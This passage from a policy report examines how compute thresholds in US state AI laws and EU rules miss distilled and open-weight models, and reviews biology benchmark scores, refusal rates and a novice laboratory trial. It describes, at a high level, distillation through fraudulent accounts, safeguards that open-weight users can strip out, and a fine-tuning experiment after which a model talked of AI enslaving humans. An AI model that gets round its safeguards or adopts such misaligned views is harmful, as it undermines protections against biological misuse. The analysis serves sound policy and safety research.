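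The performance effect provides some warning. A dangerous capability will probably appear first in a model from a large company, which the laws require to test for it. Governments can use the time before smaller developers catch up to improve their defences, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA or detecting outbreaks sooner. If those defences improve enough, the capability could become less dangerous. The length of the warning depends on g. If g is 10x a year, a capability that first appears at the American threshold reaches the EU's in about 12 months.

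Open-weight models may shorten it further. SecureBio's estimate, mentioned earlier, puts them only about four months behind closed ones. Suppose a company trains a closed model with 10^26 operations, and an open-weight developer matches it four months later using the best methods available. The open model would take 6.9 × 10^25 operations if g is 3x, or 2.6 × 10^25 if g is 60x. Both figures are above the EU's threshold and below the American one. Anyone could then download the model, so a malicious user wouldn't need to wait for the cost of training to fall.

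Barnett argues that a training threshold works only while models below it remain safe, and that governments must lower it once they don't. Barnett is discussing a ban on training above the threshold, which is far stricter than a duty to assess and disclose, but the same reasoning applies to both. A falling threshold would quickly reach small firms, however. If g is 10x, legislators would have to cut the threshold to 10^25 operations after one year and to 10^23 after three to keep covering a capability that first took 10^26. A training run of 10^23 operations costs about $140,000 at current prices. In May 2025, Epoch AI already knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23.

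Kumar and Manning examine a threshold that moves with the frontier instead, such as one covering any model within a factor of ten of the largest yet trained. They expect it to cover about 15 new models a year through 2028, with a 90 percent range of roughly 6 to 35. This would suit a regulator with limited staff and spare almost every startup, and California has taken a similar approach by instructing that SB 53's definition be kept at the frontier. But the threshold would rise while the compute needed for a dangerous ability fell. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year. If that continued and g were 10x, the ratio of the threshold to the compute needed for any given capability would grow 50-fold every year.

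## Can distillation produce a bio-capable model outside the duties?

Distillation can produce a very capable model outside the duties, because none of the laws counts the compute used to train the stronger model that the distilled model learned from. It is much less clear whether the distilled model would also acquire dangerous biological ability. In 2026 American AI companies accused Chinese rivals of copying their models on a huge scale, but the figures they gave were numbers of conversations and accounts, which don't measure what a copy can do in biology.

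### How a student learns from a teacher

In distillation, a model called the student learns from a stronger model called the teacher. A developer can do this without the teacher's weights, by sending the teacher many questions and training the student to predict the answers word by word, just as it would learn from ordinary text.

Distillation saves compute because the student model trains on clean examples, often with the reasoning written out, while the teacher had to be trained on an enormous amount of messy text to learn the same patterns. A smaller model can therefore learn a skill from far fewer tokens. It normally still needs its own pre-training on ordinary text, which also takes compute.

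Suppose a large company trains a teacher with 400 billion active parameters on 50 trillion tokens. A startup then trains a student with 30 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens of ordinary text, plus 500 billion tokens that the teacher wrote. The usual formulas, six operations per parameter per token for training and two for generating text, give these figures:

| Use of compute | Operations | Counts toward the student's total in the three states? | Counts in the EU? |
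|---|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher | 1.2 × 10^26 | No | No |
| Generating the teacher's outputs | 4 × 10^23 | Probably not | Yes |
| Training the student on ordinary text | 2.7 × 10^24 | Yes | Yes |
| Training the student on the teacher's outputs | 9 × 10^22 | Yes | Yes |

The teacher's training compute is above the American threshold of 10^26 operations. The student's total is 2.8 × 10^24 under the states' rules and 3.2 × 10^24 under the EU's, so it is below both thresholds. At $140 million per 10^26 operations, the startup's training run costs about $4 million.

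### Whose compute counts

Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes New York's definition of a frontier model as taken nearly verbatim from California's SB 53. The definition includes compute used for modifications that the developer "applies to a preceding foundation model". Distillation doesn't modify the teacher but trains a separate model on its answers, so the natural reading leaves out the 1.2 × 10^26 operations used to train the teacher. A regulator might argue that generating training data is part of training, but in this example that would add only 4 × 10^23 operations.

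The EU does count the compute used to generate training data, but the startup would still need about 7 trillion more tokens from the teacher model to reach 10^25 FLOP. If it distilled into a downloaded open-weight model, the compute used to train that model would count too.

If legislators added the teacher's compute to the student's, the rule would catch far too many models. A tiny model that a hobbyist trained on a few thousand chatbot answers would count as a frontier model. Much of the text on the web now comes from chatbots, so almost any new model might also count as another model's student. A workable rule has to measure how much the student gained from the teacher, or at least use the student's cost as a rough substitute.

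Better monitoring of chips wouldn't solve the problem either, because the startup in the example could report every operation truthfully and still have no duties. Monitoring could help regulators check whether such reports are true. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all rely on the compute figures that developers report, and none has an independent technical way to verify that developers haven't used distillation to get around a threshold.

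In the EU, a student model that nearly matched its teacher in all areas would be a natural candidate for designation as a systemic-risk model, provided that someone tested it and told the Commission the results.

### New York's distillation clause

New York's legislature tried to close the gap. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or one produced by "knowledge distillation" from such a model at a compute cost above $5 million.

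In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *The RAISE Act*, before the bill passed, its Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, called the clause largely a response to DeepSeek. He didn't want the law to apply only to the first companies to reach a capability while followers, especially overseas, introduced similar risks. He conceded that the clause would have missed the DeepSeek model that had caught everyone's attention, because he thought its teacher, OpenAI's o1, had used less than 10^26 operations.

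The clause would have covered very few startups. A company had duties only if it had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models, including distilled ones. A startup that spent $6 million on each distilled model would have had to train 17 of them to pass that limit. Bores stressed the limit throughout the interview and estimated that the whole act would cover a single-digit or perhaps low double-digit number of companies.

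The clause would probably have mattered most for small models made by companies that the act covered anyway. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) notes that leading laboratories routinely distil their own models into cheaper versions for customers. Under the 2025 text, a company that had spent $150 million on a flagship and $10 million on its distilled version would have needed a safety protocol for both. It could not have released either if doing so created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which included 100 or more deaths or serious injuries from a biological weapon. Under the amended act, the smaller model needs no assessment if its own training stays below 10^26.

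Even so, the clause had several holes:

- The act measured the cost of the final training run only. A developer that took an existing open-weight model and trained it on the 500 billion teacher tokens in the example would have spent about $130,000, a small fraction of $5 million.
- The teacher itself had to be above 10^26. Many open-weight models, which are the easiest teachers for a startup to use lawfully, are well below that, and so are students that might become teachers in turn.
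- Distillation meant a "supervised learning technique", in which the student learns to imitate given answers. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek also had Claude, its model, grade answers for use in reinforcement learning, which might not have counted.
- The student had to have "similar or equivalent capabilities" to the teacher's. A model that matched its teacher in biology but was poor at everything else could have fallen outside.

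The $5 million floor would also have weakened over time. At the price used above, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 operations. If chips become 1.65 times as efficient each year and rental prices stay the same, it would buy almost 10^25 after two years, and better methods would get more capability from each operation. A developer might not have known whether the clause applied, since many companies keep their models' training compute secret.

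### Why the clause disappeared

The March 2026 amendment dropped the clause, and MultiState confirms that the final definition leaves out distilled models. The National Law Review described the clause as part of the law in January, before the change.

There doesn't seem to be a published reason for this deletion. The legislature's findings in the amending bill (New York State Senate text) cover transparency and incident reporting but not distillation. When Hochul signed the original act, she wrote of an agreement on "certain clarifications", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Her examples were published frameworks and the 72-hour limit for reporting incidents.

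Legislators most likely dropped the distillation clause because California's law had none. Matching California's law may make it easier for large developers to comply in several states, as Morrison Foerster notes. In the same interview, Bores recalled that he had copied a California rule on tech workers' inventions word for word and won the industry's support because companies would have nothing new to do. If legislators adopted California's definition as a package, they may have dropped the clause without deciding that the gap was harmless.

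Nathan Labenz, who hosted the interview, had predicted that the clause would be one of the act's most contentious parts, and asked what would be lost by deleting it. Bores answered that the act would then not cover anything like DeepSeek. That was true of DeepSeek-style companies that stay below 10^26, but a distilled model whose own training exceeds the threshold is still a frontier model.

### The 2026 disclosures

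In February 2026, Anthropic published the most detailed accusations. It said that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, in violation of its terms and regional restrictions. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. It also said that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

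According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that month that DeepSeek employees had systematically collected outputs from OpenAI's models. Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate that Google had also reported distillation by Chinese companies, but she considered Anthropic's account the most detailed of the three.

By September, Anthropic had attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Alibaba's total is about nine times the February total for all three companies. Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed live customer conversations through Claude and trained on its replies. Financial Express' *What is AI distillation* reports that Anthropic counted seven Chinese laboratories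 that had tried to distil Claude since February.

Even campaigns this large would add little to a compute count. If each of the 151 million exchanges produced 10,000 tokens, a generous guess, Alibaba would have collected about 1.5 trillion tokens. A teacher with 400 billion active parameters would need 1.2 × 10^24 operations to generate them, or 12 percent of the EU's threshold.

The closest thing to an independent check is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI. The agencies accused six companies (StepFun, Z.AI and those already mentioned) of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. They called distillation the core of these companies' strategy, and said DeepSeek's published training cost was misleading because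 it leaves out the true cost of the data. That is a fair objection if the figure is used to measure what the model cost to develop, but it doesn't change the price of each training operation.

The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train V3 and R1, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after both had come out. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1. If they didn't, the error is a reason for caution about the advisory's finer details.

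The agencies' description of DeepSeek is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's count. At 10,000 tokens each, 150,000 exchanges come to 1.5 billion tokens, about 0.01 percent of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek pre-trained V3. DeepSeek may have taken much more from other companies, and a small set of good reasoning examples can matter more than its size suggests, so the number of exchanges can't show how much of a student model's ability came from its teacher.

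Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment. China's commerce ministry denied the agencies' allegations and said the United States had "extensively distilled Chinese models", according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*. China has also defended distillation as a common industry technique. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the charge of using fraudulent accounts. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reported that China had threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain its models. According to an analysis from Fudan University, the accusations are a sign that future American export controls and sanctions will target models and algorithms more directly.

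Anthropic has a stake in that outcome. It supports export controls on chips and argues that Chinese progress looks like evidence against those controls only because outsiders can't see the distillation behind it. If that is right, some of the rapid catch-up described earlier depends on access to stronger models and might slow if companies could cut off that access.

In its policy framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed that governments create channels for large developers to report distillation attacks to an agency and to each other. The agency could then learn of some distilled models that compute thresholds would miss. These reports wouldn't cover a startup that distils an open-weight model with the owner's permission, even if the resulting model were just as capable.

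### Does biological ability carry over?

Anthropic warns that models built through illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop people from using AI to develop biological weapons, but it gives no test results for this. In its February account, Anthropic says the three companies were after reasoning, coding and the use of software tools. The agencies name skills such as mathematics, legal work and creative writing, and neither list includes biology.

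There is good reason to think distillation transfers hazardous knowledge badly. A student model learns from its teacher's answers, so each refusal leaves a gap in the student's training data. The leading companies' filters also block a lot of harmless biology, so a developer distilling from their models would get rather little material close to the dangerous topics.

But a student doesn't get all its biology from the teacher. Its pre-training text may include textbooks and research papers, but it may lack the ability to use them well, such as by noticing that two results conflict or working out why an experiment failed. A teacher demonstrates that kind of reasoning in chemistry, medicine and even software debugging, where it has no reason to refuse. If the reasoning transfers between subjects, a student could get better at hazardous biology without training on any hazardous answers.

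Anthropic's warning is more convincing about safeguards than about ability. Most of the refusals LatchBio saw with GPT-5.5 came from filters that run outside the model, on OpenAI's servers. A student model can learn to imitate the teacher's own refusals if its developer leaves them in the training data, but distillation doesn't copy the separate filters. The developer has to build its own, and if it releases the weights, anyone who runs the model can leave those filters out.

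An open-weight teacher may also leave a smaller gap in the training data, because such models answered many dangerous prompts in SecureBio's tests. But these models are somewhat weaker than the best closed ones, which limits what a student model can learn from them.

In the interview with Bores, Labenz described an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned an OpenAI model on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code, at a cost of about $25. The model then began to express admiration for Hitler and talk of AI enslaving humans, although the examples contained nothing of the kind. This is evidence that training on one subject can change a model's behaviour on others, but not that the model gains knowledge or skill in them, which is what matters for a biological weapon.

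Direct evidence would require comparing models trained in different ways. A laboratory could take three copies of the same small model, train one on a strong teacher model's answers about general science, train another on the same amount of science text written by people, and leave the third unchanged. It would then give all three the same biology tests and score refusals separately from wrong answers, so that greater willingness to answer wasn't mistaken for greater ability. If the model trained on the teacher's answers clearly outscored the one trained on human text, distillation would have passed on something useful in biology that the human text did not.

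The 2026 disclosures contain no comparison like this. DeepSeek's account of distilling R1's reasoning into V3 comes closest, but it relies on general tests. Companies with strong teacher models and established biological tests are best placed to run the experiment, and they already distil their own models.

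## Do models below the thresholds already have dangerous biological capability?

Some language models trained with far less than 10^26 operations already outscore experts on written tests of practical virology, but it is much less certain that they are dangerous. In the largest laboratory trial so far, novices with language models did little better than novices with only the internet. But that trial used models from mid-2025, and the best open-weight models are now probably stronger than those.

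### What the tests measure

Much of the work in a laboratory is figuring out why an experiment failed, so a model can pass a biology exam and still be of little use there. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies risks from new biotechnology, built the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) to measure skill at this kind of troubleshooting. Its paper, *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, explains that researchers learn the skill mostly from colleagues, not textbooks.

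SecureBio also has three related tests. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) covers practical work with the pathogens that experts worry most about being misused. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) covers routine methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs. World-Class Biology (WCB) has open-ended research questions that only a handful of specialists could answer.

Each question in VCT, HPCT and MBCT lists several statements, typically four to ten. The model must select every correct statement and no incorrect one, so random guessing has at most a 1-in-16 chance of getting a question right.

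This strict scoring magnifies modest differences in knowledge. If a test-taker judges each statement correctly with probability p, and the judgements are independent, the chance of getting a six-statement question right is p^6, which is about 21 percent when p is 0.77 and about 53 percent when p is 0.9. On the VCT questions without images, experts scored close to 21 percent and Beam, Reflection AI's open-weight model, scored close to 53 percent. Beam's score is about two and a half times the experts', but it may be right about each statement only somewhat more often than they are.

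The experts answered questions in their own specialties and could use the internet. They averaged 22.1 percent on the full VCT, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 percent and beat 94 percent of the experts. The test probably understates what experts can do, because in a real laboratory they can also ask a colleague or repeat the experiment.

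### How open-weight models score

Reflection AI ran all four tests on Beam and 12 other open-weight models. The table shows these results alongside those SecureBio obtained in April 2026 for GPT-5.5, a leading closed model from OpenAI.

| Test | Questions Reflection used | Expert reference | Beam | Best open-weight score | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT, without images | 107 | 21.1% | 52.0% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) | Not comparable |
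| HPCT | 100 | 31% | 61.0% | 61.0% (Beam) | 64.7% |
| MBCT | 200 | 33% | 48.5% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) | 56.2% |
| WCB | 96 | 14% | 37.9% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) | 53.2% |

GPT-5.5 scored 52.0 percent on a version of VCT that includes images, so its result doesn't belong in the first row. The HPCT comparison is rough because Reflection used a later release of the test.

All 13 open-weight models beat the expert reference on both HPCT and MBCT. The lowest score on HPCT was 48.3 percent. Each test has only about 100 questions, so a different selection could easily move a score by nearly ten points. Beam's first place on HPCT is therefore weak evidence that it is the best model, especially as five models finished within one point of each other. But its 30-point lead over the experts is far too large to be due to chance.

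The gap between open and closed models is clearer on WCB, where Kimi K3 scored about 5 points below GPT-5.5 and Beam about 15 points below it. On MBCT, however, Kimi K3 scored higher than GPT-5.5.

Reflection had some reason to want its rivals to score high, because its case for releasing Beam depends on other open-weight models being just as capable, but it had no such reason to exaggerate Beam's own scores.

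### OpenAI's worst-case study

Ordinary test scores can understate the risk from an open-weight model, because users can train it further. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers trained a version to be as good at biology as they could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compares this version with o3 and with other companies' open-weight models. The paper assumes an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who is much more capable than a lone novice.

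On OpenAI's tests, the special version scored one point higher than o3 on unwritten laboratory knowledge and lower on everything else. It was much worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On SecureBio's four tests, it did about as well as o3 on average, and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528, a reasoning model that could also search the web.

OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" level for biology, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. On this evidence, gpt-oss was a little short of that level even in the worst case. OpenAI wanted to release the model, so it had an interest in that result. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't give the rival models the same extra training, so they probably underestimated what those models could do.

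The study also found that gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict, even though OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of some biology-related data in its training. A small developer may therefore produce a model that is good at biology without trying to. In another experiment, the researchers had several copies of the model answer each question and took the most common answer. This didn't improve scores on the two tests where they tried it, which fits the earlier point that repeated attempts help less when checking an answer is hard.

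These results are now old. When the study appeared, OpenAI was already treating a newer closed model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, has evaluated GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (July 2026) describes the model's overall capabilities as similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, months after ChatGPT Agent. If GLM-5.2's biological ability matches its general ability, an open-weight model has probably passed the point at which OpenAI began treating its own models as High.

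### Training compute and the legal thresholds

Few developers publish enough to estimate a model's training compute. DeepSeek R1-0528 builds on DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations to train. Moonshot AI reported 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens for Kimi K2, which gives about 3.0 × 10^24 operations by the usual formula. OpenAI reported 2.1 million processor-hours of training for gpt-oss-120b, or roughly 3 × 10^24 operations at the chip speed assumed earlier. The estimate for Beam includes its reinforcement learning.

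| Model | Estimated training compute | American threshold (10^26) | EU threshold (10^25) | Biological results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 3.3 × 10^24, plus later training | Below | Below | 3 to 5 points behind the special gpt-oss on SecureBio's tests |
| Kimi K2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | Below | Below | Level with the special gpt-oss in unwritten laboratory knowledge |
| gpt-oss-120b | 3 × 10^24 | Below | Below | Special version about level with o3 on SecureBio's tests |
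| Beam | 1.2 × 10^25 | Below | Probably above | Above the expert reference on all four tests |
| GLM-5.2 | Unknown | Probably below | Unclear | 56.4% on VCT, 60.7% on HPCT |
| Kimi K3 | Unknown | Probably below | Unclear | 50.5% on VCT, 60% on HPCT |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Unknown | Probably below | Unclear | 52% on VCT, 38.2% on WCB |

"Probably below" is a guess based on the formula. A model trained on as many tokens as Reflection used for Beam would need about 700 billion active parameters, 30 times as many as Beam has, to reach 10^26 operations in pre-training. None of the four models with estimates has more than 37 billion active parameters. Reinforcement learning could narrow the gap, but only if it were done on a much larger scale than Beam's.

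Z.ai would avoid most of the American duties even if this guess were wrong. CAISI gives its 2025 revenue as $105 million and its market value in July 2026 as $65 billion, so it resembles the rich laboratory with little revenue described earlier. Its revenue is too low for it to be a large frontier developer in California in 2026, unless it has an affiliate with much higher revenue. Z.ai's revenue has doubled every year since 2022. If that continued, it would pass the $500 million threshold in 2028, and the heavier duties could apply from 2029.

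### Willingness and ability

CAISI's published evaluations provide limited evidence about biological capability. For GLM-5.2, CAISI used a private set of sensitive biology questions to measure how often the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave. It didn't check whether the answers were correct, so a confident but useless answer would count as compliance. GLM-5.2 answered less often than the other Chinese models tested but much more often than the American ones. For Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier model from Moonshot, CAISI lists cybersecurity, software engineering, scientific knowledge and mathematics as the areas it evaluated.

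Reflection also tested how often the same 13 models refuse dangerous requests, using 398 high-risk biology requests from SecureBio's refusal test. Meta's Muse Glimmer refused 77.1 percent of them, Beam 64.6 percent and gpt-oss-120b 61.3 percent. None of the other ten refused more than 35.9 percent. GLM-5.2, which had the highest VCT score, was one of those ten, so it answered most of the requests that SecureBio thinks a model should refuse.

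The three higher rates show that an open-weight developer can train a model to refuse many dangerous requests. But this training offers limited protection because, as CAISI notes, people who run a model on their own computers can get around its safeguards. Ability is therefore a more important measure than refusal for open-weight models.

### Models under 30 billion parameters

Beam used relatively little training compute, but it has 501 billion parameters in total, far too many to run on an ordinary laptop. Prateek Puri of RAND, a research organisation, studied models that people can run more easily. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) defines a "low-compute" model as one with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Even a 30-billion-parameter model would need about 56 trillion training tokens to reach the EU's threshold and ten times as many to reach the American one. Practically all models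 of this size are therefore outside the biological misuse duties.

Puri collected the scores of more than 5,000 open models from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a website that hosts models, and averaged each model's scores on six general tests of abilities such as mathematics, reasoning and following instructions. The model size needed to average 35 percent fell about tenfold in a year.

A model a tenth the size can take far more than a tenth of the compute to train, because developers often train small models on more text. A 70-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens takes 8.4 × 10^23 operations, while a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion takes 6.3 × 10^23, only a quarter less.

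Puri then estimated how much computing power an attacker would need for disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning and deepfake campaigns like those in real cases. Ten older data-centre chips, costing a few thousand dollars second-hand, would be enough for any one of them. This is evidence that attackers could afford to run the models, but Puri acknowledges that nobody has fully proven that models of this size would do the work well enough.

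None of the simulated campaigns involves biology. One of the six leaderboard tests, GPQA, includes graduate-level biology questions alongside physics and chemistry, but it doesn't measure how well a model could help with a weapon. Puri suggests, but doesn't test, that an attacker might need very little computing power to design a deadly pathogen. The paper is therefore useful evidence that general abilities spread to small models, but it provides almost no evidence about how well those models could help with a biological weapon.

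Puri found that common research and business tasks, such as predicting protein structures, use more computing power than any of the simulated campaigns. A limit low enough to stop the campaigns would therefore also stop many legitimate users, which supports the earlier concern about lowering thresholds.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Even a model that can give the right answer may not help a novice, who has to ask the right question, recognise a bad reply and then do the work by hand. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet.

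The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the laboratory work of producing a virus. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers gave them goals and an equipped laboratory but no instructions. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI. Three of the tasks formed a core sequence, and the researchers chose completion of all three as the main measure of success in advance.

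Only 4 of the 77 people with language models completed the core sequence (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6 percent). With so few successes, the models could have substantially raised or lowered the success rate. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the first rate to the second runs from 0.24 to 2.62.

The group with language models had a higher success rate in four of the five individual tasks. The strongest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent of people succeeded with models and 55.3 percent without. This difference fell just short of statistical significance, but it was significant among people who attended nearly every session. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, more people completed 21 of those steps with models than without.

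After seeing these results, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a single statistical model. They estimated that access to language models makes success in a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both a moderate reduction in the success rate and more than a doubling, but under the statistical model there is an 85.5 percent probability that access helps. The estimate for the whole core sequence is 1.32, which would mean about two more successes per hundred people, given the 6.6 percent success rate without AI.

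This estimate deserves some caution because the researchers chose the analysis after the trial. But the planned comparison had too little statistical power to support a firm conclusion. The researchers had expected success rates of 18.8 percent without models and 40.4 percent with them. The actual rate without models was much lower, which left the trial with only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

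### Why the trial doesn't settle the question

The trial used the best models available in mid-2025, including o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and GPT-5 became available partway through. On the full VCT, the best OpenAI score has since risen from o3's 43.8 percent to GPT-5.5's 52.0 percent. That increase alone might not help a novice much, but newer models can also carry out longer tasks and use specialist software. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

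Better models and more experienced users could also reduce some of the problems seen in the study. Participants often failed to get accurate answers in the task that required exact genetic sequences, and 40 percent of those with models never uploaded an image, though a photograph can help a model diagnose a problem. Other problems may last longer. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single language model, probably because watching someone handle equipment teaches things that text doesn't.

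The trial also made the work easier than it would be for an attacker. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and didn't ask anyone to combine them into a complete project. These choices probably raised the success rate in both groups, so we can't infer from them whether language models would help more or less outside the trial.

The trial also did not include people with scientific training, who may benefit more. Three specialists spent about 22 hours questioning GPT-5.5 for SecureBio. They thought its tendency to leave out practical details would probably limit how much it helped novices, but that it could still help experienced people plan their work.

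Reflection tested novices with open-weight models, but on a much smaller scale. It gave 20 people without a scientific education five hours to write a laboratory plan involving a dangerous virus. Nine of the ten who used Beam and eight of the ten who used Kimi K3 scored zero. One Kimi K3 user scored 56, about 85 percent of that group's combined total.

Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help. The trial can't support such a firm conclusion, because it was very small and had no group without AI. If a model enabled one novice in ten to write a good plan, a group of ten would still have no successes about 35 percent of the time. One Kimi K3 user's high score also matters more than the median of zero, because an attack needs only one capable person. But nobody tested that person's plan in a laboratory, and turning a good plan into a weapon would still take much more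 work.

### When every new model adds only a little

Reflection rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited" because the model adds little to what comparable open-weight models already offer. OpenAI made a similar comparison when it decided to release gpt-oss. This comparison is reasonable for a single release decision, because withholding one model does little good if an equally capable one is already online.

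However, the same reasoning can allow a large increase in risk when developers repeat it over many releases. If each new model scores 4 points higher than the last, five releases add 20 points, yet every developer can correctly report that its own model made little difference.

California's definition of catastrophic risk is stricter on this point, because it excludes information available elsewhere only if the source isn't another AI model. But this doesn't affect Beam, which is below the threshold.

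### How strong the case is

There is strong evidence that a model below the American threshold can give expert-level answers about virology. Beam did so with about an eighth of the threshold's compute. The evidence that such answers bring a novice much closer to a weapon is weak. The best estimate of the benefit, 1.4 times per task, comes from closed models, and the true benefit may be zero or negative.

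Even if that estimate is right, a 1.4-fold increase in a tiny probability still leaves a tiny probability for any one person. The risk becomes significant if many people try, or if the benefit is much larger for people with some training. Both are plausible with open-weight models, but nobody has measured either. The evidence justifies testing models like GLM-5.2 and Beam for biological risk, but not assuming that they are dangerous. The evidence is weaker for models under 30 billion parameters, because the biological results above come mostly from much larger models.

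A repeat of the laboratory trial with a current open-weight model would be the most useful new evidence. It would need roughly 350 people per group, more than four times as many as Hong and colleagues had, to have a 90 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6 percent success rate. A cheaper trial could measure progress through the smaller steps, where the original two groups differed more consistently.

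## Would a lower threshold for biological models reach small firms?

Yes, a lower threshold would reach small firms, and few large ones. Among the biological sequence models with compute figures given below, the ones that used the most came from startups, a nonprofit, and a university working with a biotech company. The main precedent for a lower threshold is 10^23 operations, and a training run of that size costs about $140,000 at the price used earlier.

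### Why the general thresholds miss these models

A biological sequence model learns by predicting missing or upcoming letters in DNA, RNA or protein sequences, much as a chatbot learns by predicting text. Researchers use these models to predict a protein's shape, estimate the effect of a mutation or propose new proteins for medicines.

The three state laws cover only foundation models, which must have broad training data, general outputs and a wide range of distinct tasks. Evo 2, a DNA model from the nonprofit Arc Institute, is perhaps the hardest case to classify. Calling it general would be a stretch, because it outputs only DNA and its tasks are all biological. But a regulator could argue that it is general enough, because it was trained on genomes from all domains of life and can be adapted to many tasks.

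Even if the regulator won that argument, Evo 2 would be far below the compute threshold. Its larger version has 40 billion parameters and learned from about 9.3 trillion tokens, each a single letter of DNA. The usual formula gives:

6 × (40 × 10^9) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

Evo 2's training compute is about a forty-fifth of the American threshold and less than a quarter of the EU's. To cover Evo 2, legislators would have to both drop the generality requirement and lower the compute threshold.

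Most biological sequence models are much smaller. The largest of the 40 genomic models compared in *GENEB* (2026) have 7 billion parameters, and a model of that size would need about 2.4 trillion tokens to reach even 10^23 operations. Among protein models, *ProtModernBERT* (2026) puts ESM2-150M at about 10^21 operations and ProtBERT at 6 × 10^21. Training runs of those sizes would cost roughly $1,400 and $8,400 today.

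### What the 2023 executive order required

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) applied its 10^23 threshold to models trained on "primarily biological sequence data". Companies whose models exceeded that threshold, or the general one of 10^26, had to tell the federal government about their training plans, their security measures and who held the model's weights. They also had to share the results of safety tests, including any tests of whether the model made it easier for non-state actors to develop biological weapons.

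These were reporting duties. Unlike the EU's rules, the order's section on them didn't require a company to reduce the risk it found, but it had no revenue exemption.

That section gives no reason for choosing 10^23, but the number roughly matches the training compute of the largest biological models of the time. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* found one model above it and more than a dozen within a factor of ten. The model above it was xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese biotech company BioMap, at about 6 × 10^23. The threshold therefore seems to have covered no known American model when Biden signed the order.

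CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, took the lower threshold to mean that biological models would get more oversight than general ones. But the Commerce Department dealt with general models first. Its proposed rule on quarterly reports (Federal Register, 2024) left biological models to "a separate survey".

The department certified that this rule wouldn't significantly affect small firms, because the few companies it expected the rule to cover were all well-resourced. It couldn't easily have certified the same for the biological threshold, because it counted companies with up to $47 million in yearly revenue as small, and a company with a tenth of that revenue could pay for a training run of 10^23 operations.

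President Trump revoked the order when he took office in January 2025, as *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes, only four months after Commerce proposed its rule. There is therefore little practical experience with the biological threshold. Federal policy has since relied largely on voluntary measures and concentrated on cybersecurity, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. None of the three state laws restored the lower threshold.

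The order also left some doubt about who had to report. Its clause on models refers to "companies", while the next clause, on computing clusters, adds individuals and other organizations. On a narrow reading, a nonprofit like the Arc Institute had no duty to report a model. Commerce's proposed definition covered any American organization. The order's definition of a "dual-use foundation model", which Commerce quoted, also required training on broad data and at least tens of billions of parameters. A company with a 7-billion-parameter DNA model could have argued that the model fell outside the definition, however much compute was used to train it.

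### The gap that "primarily" left

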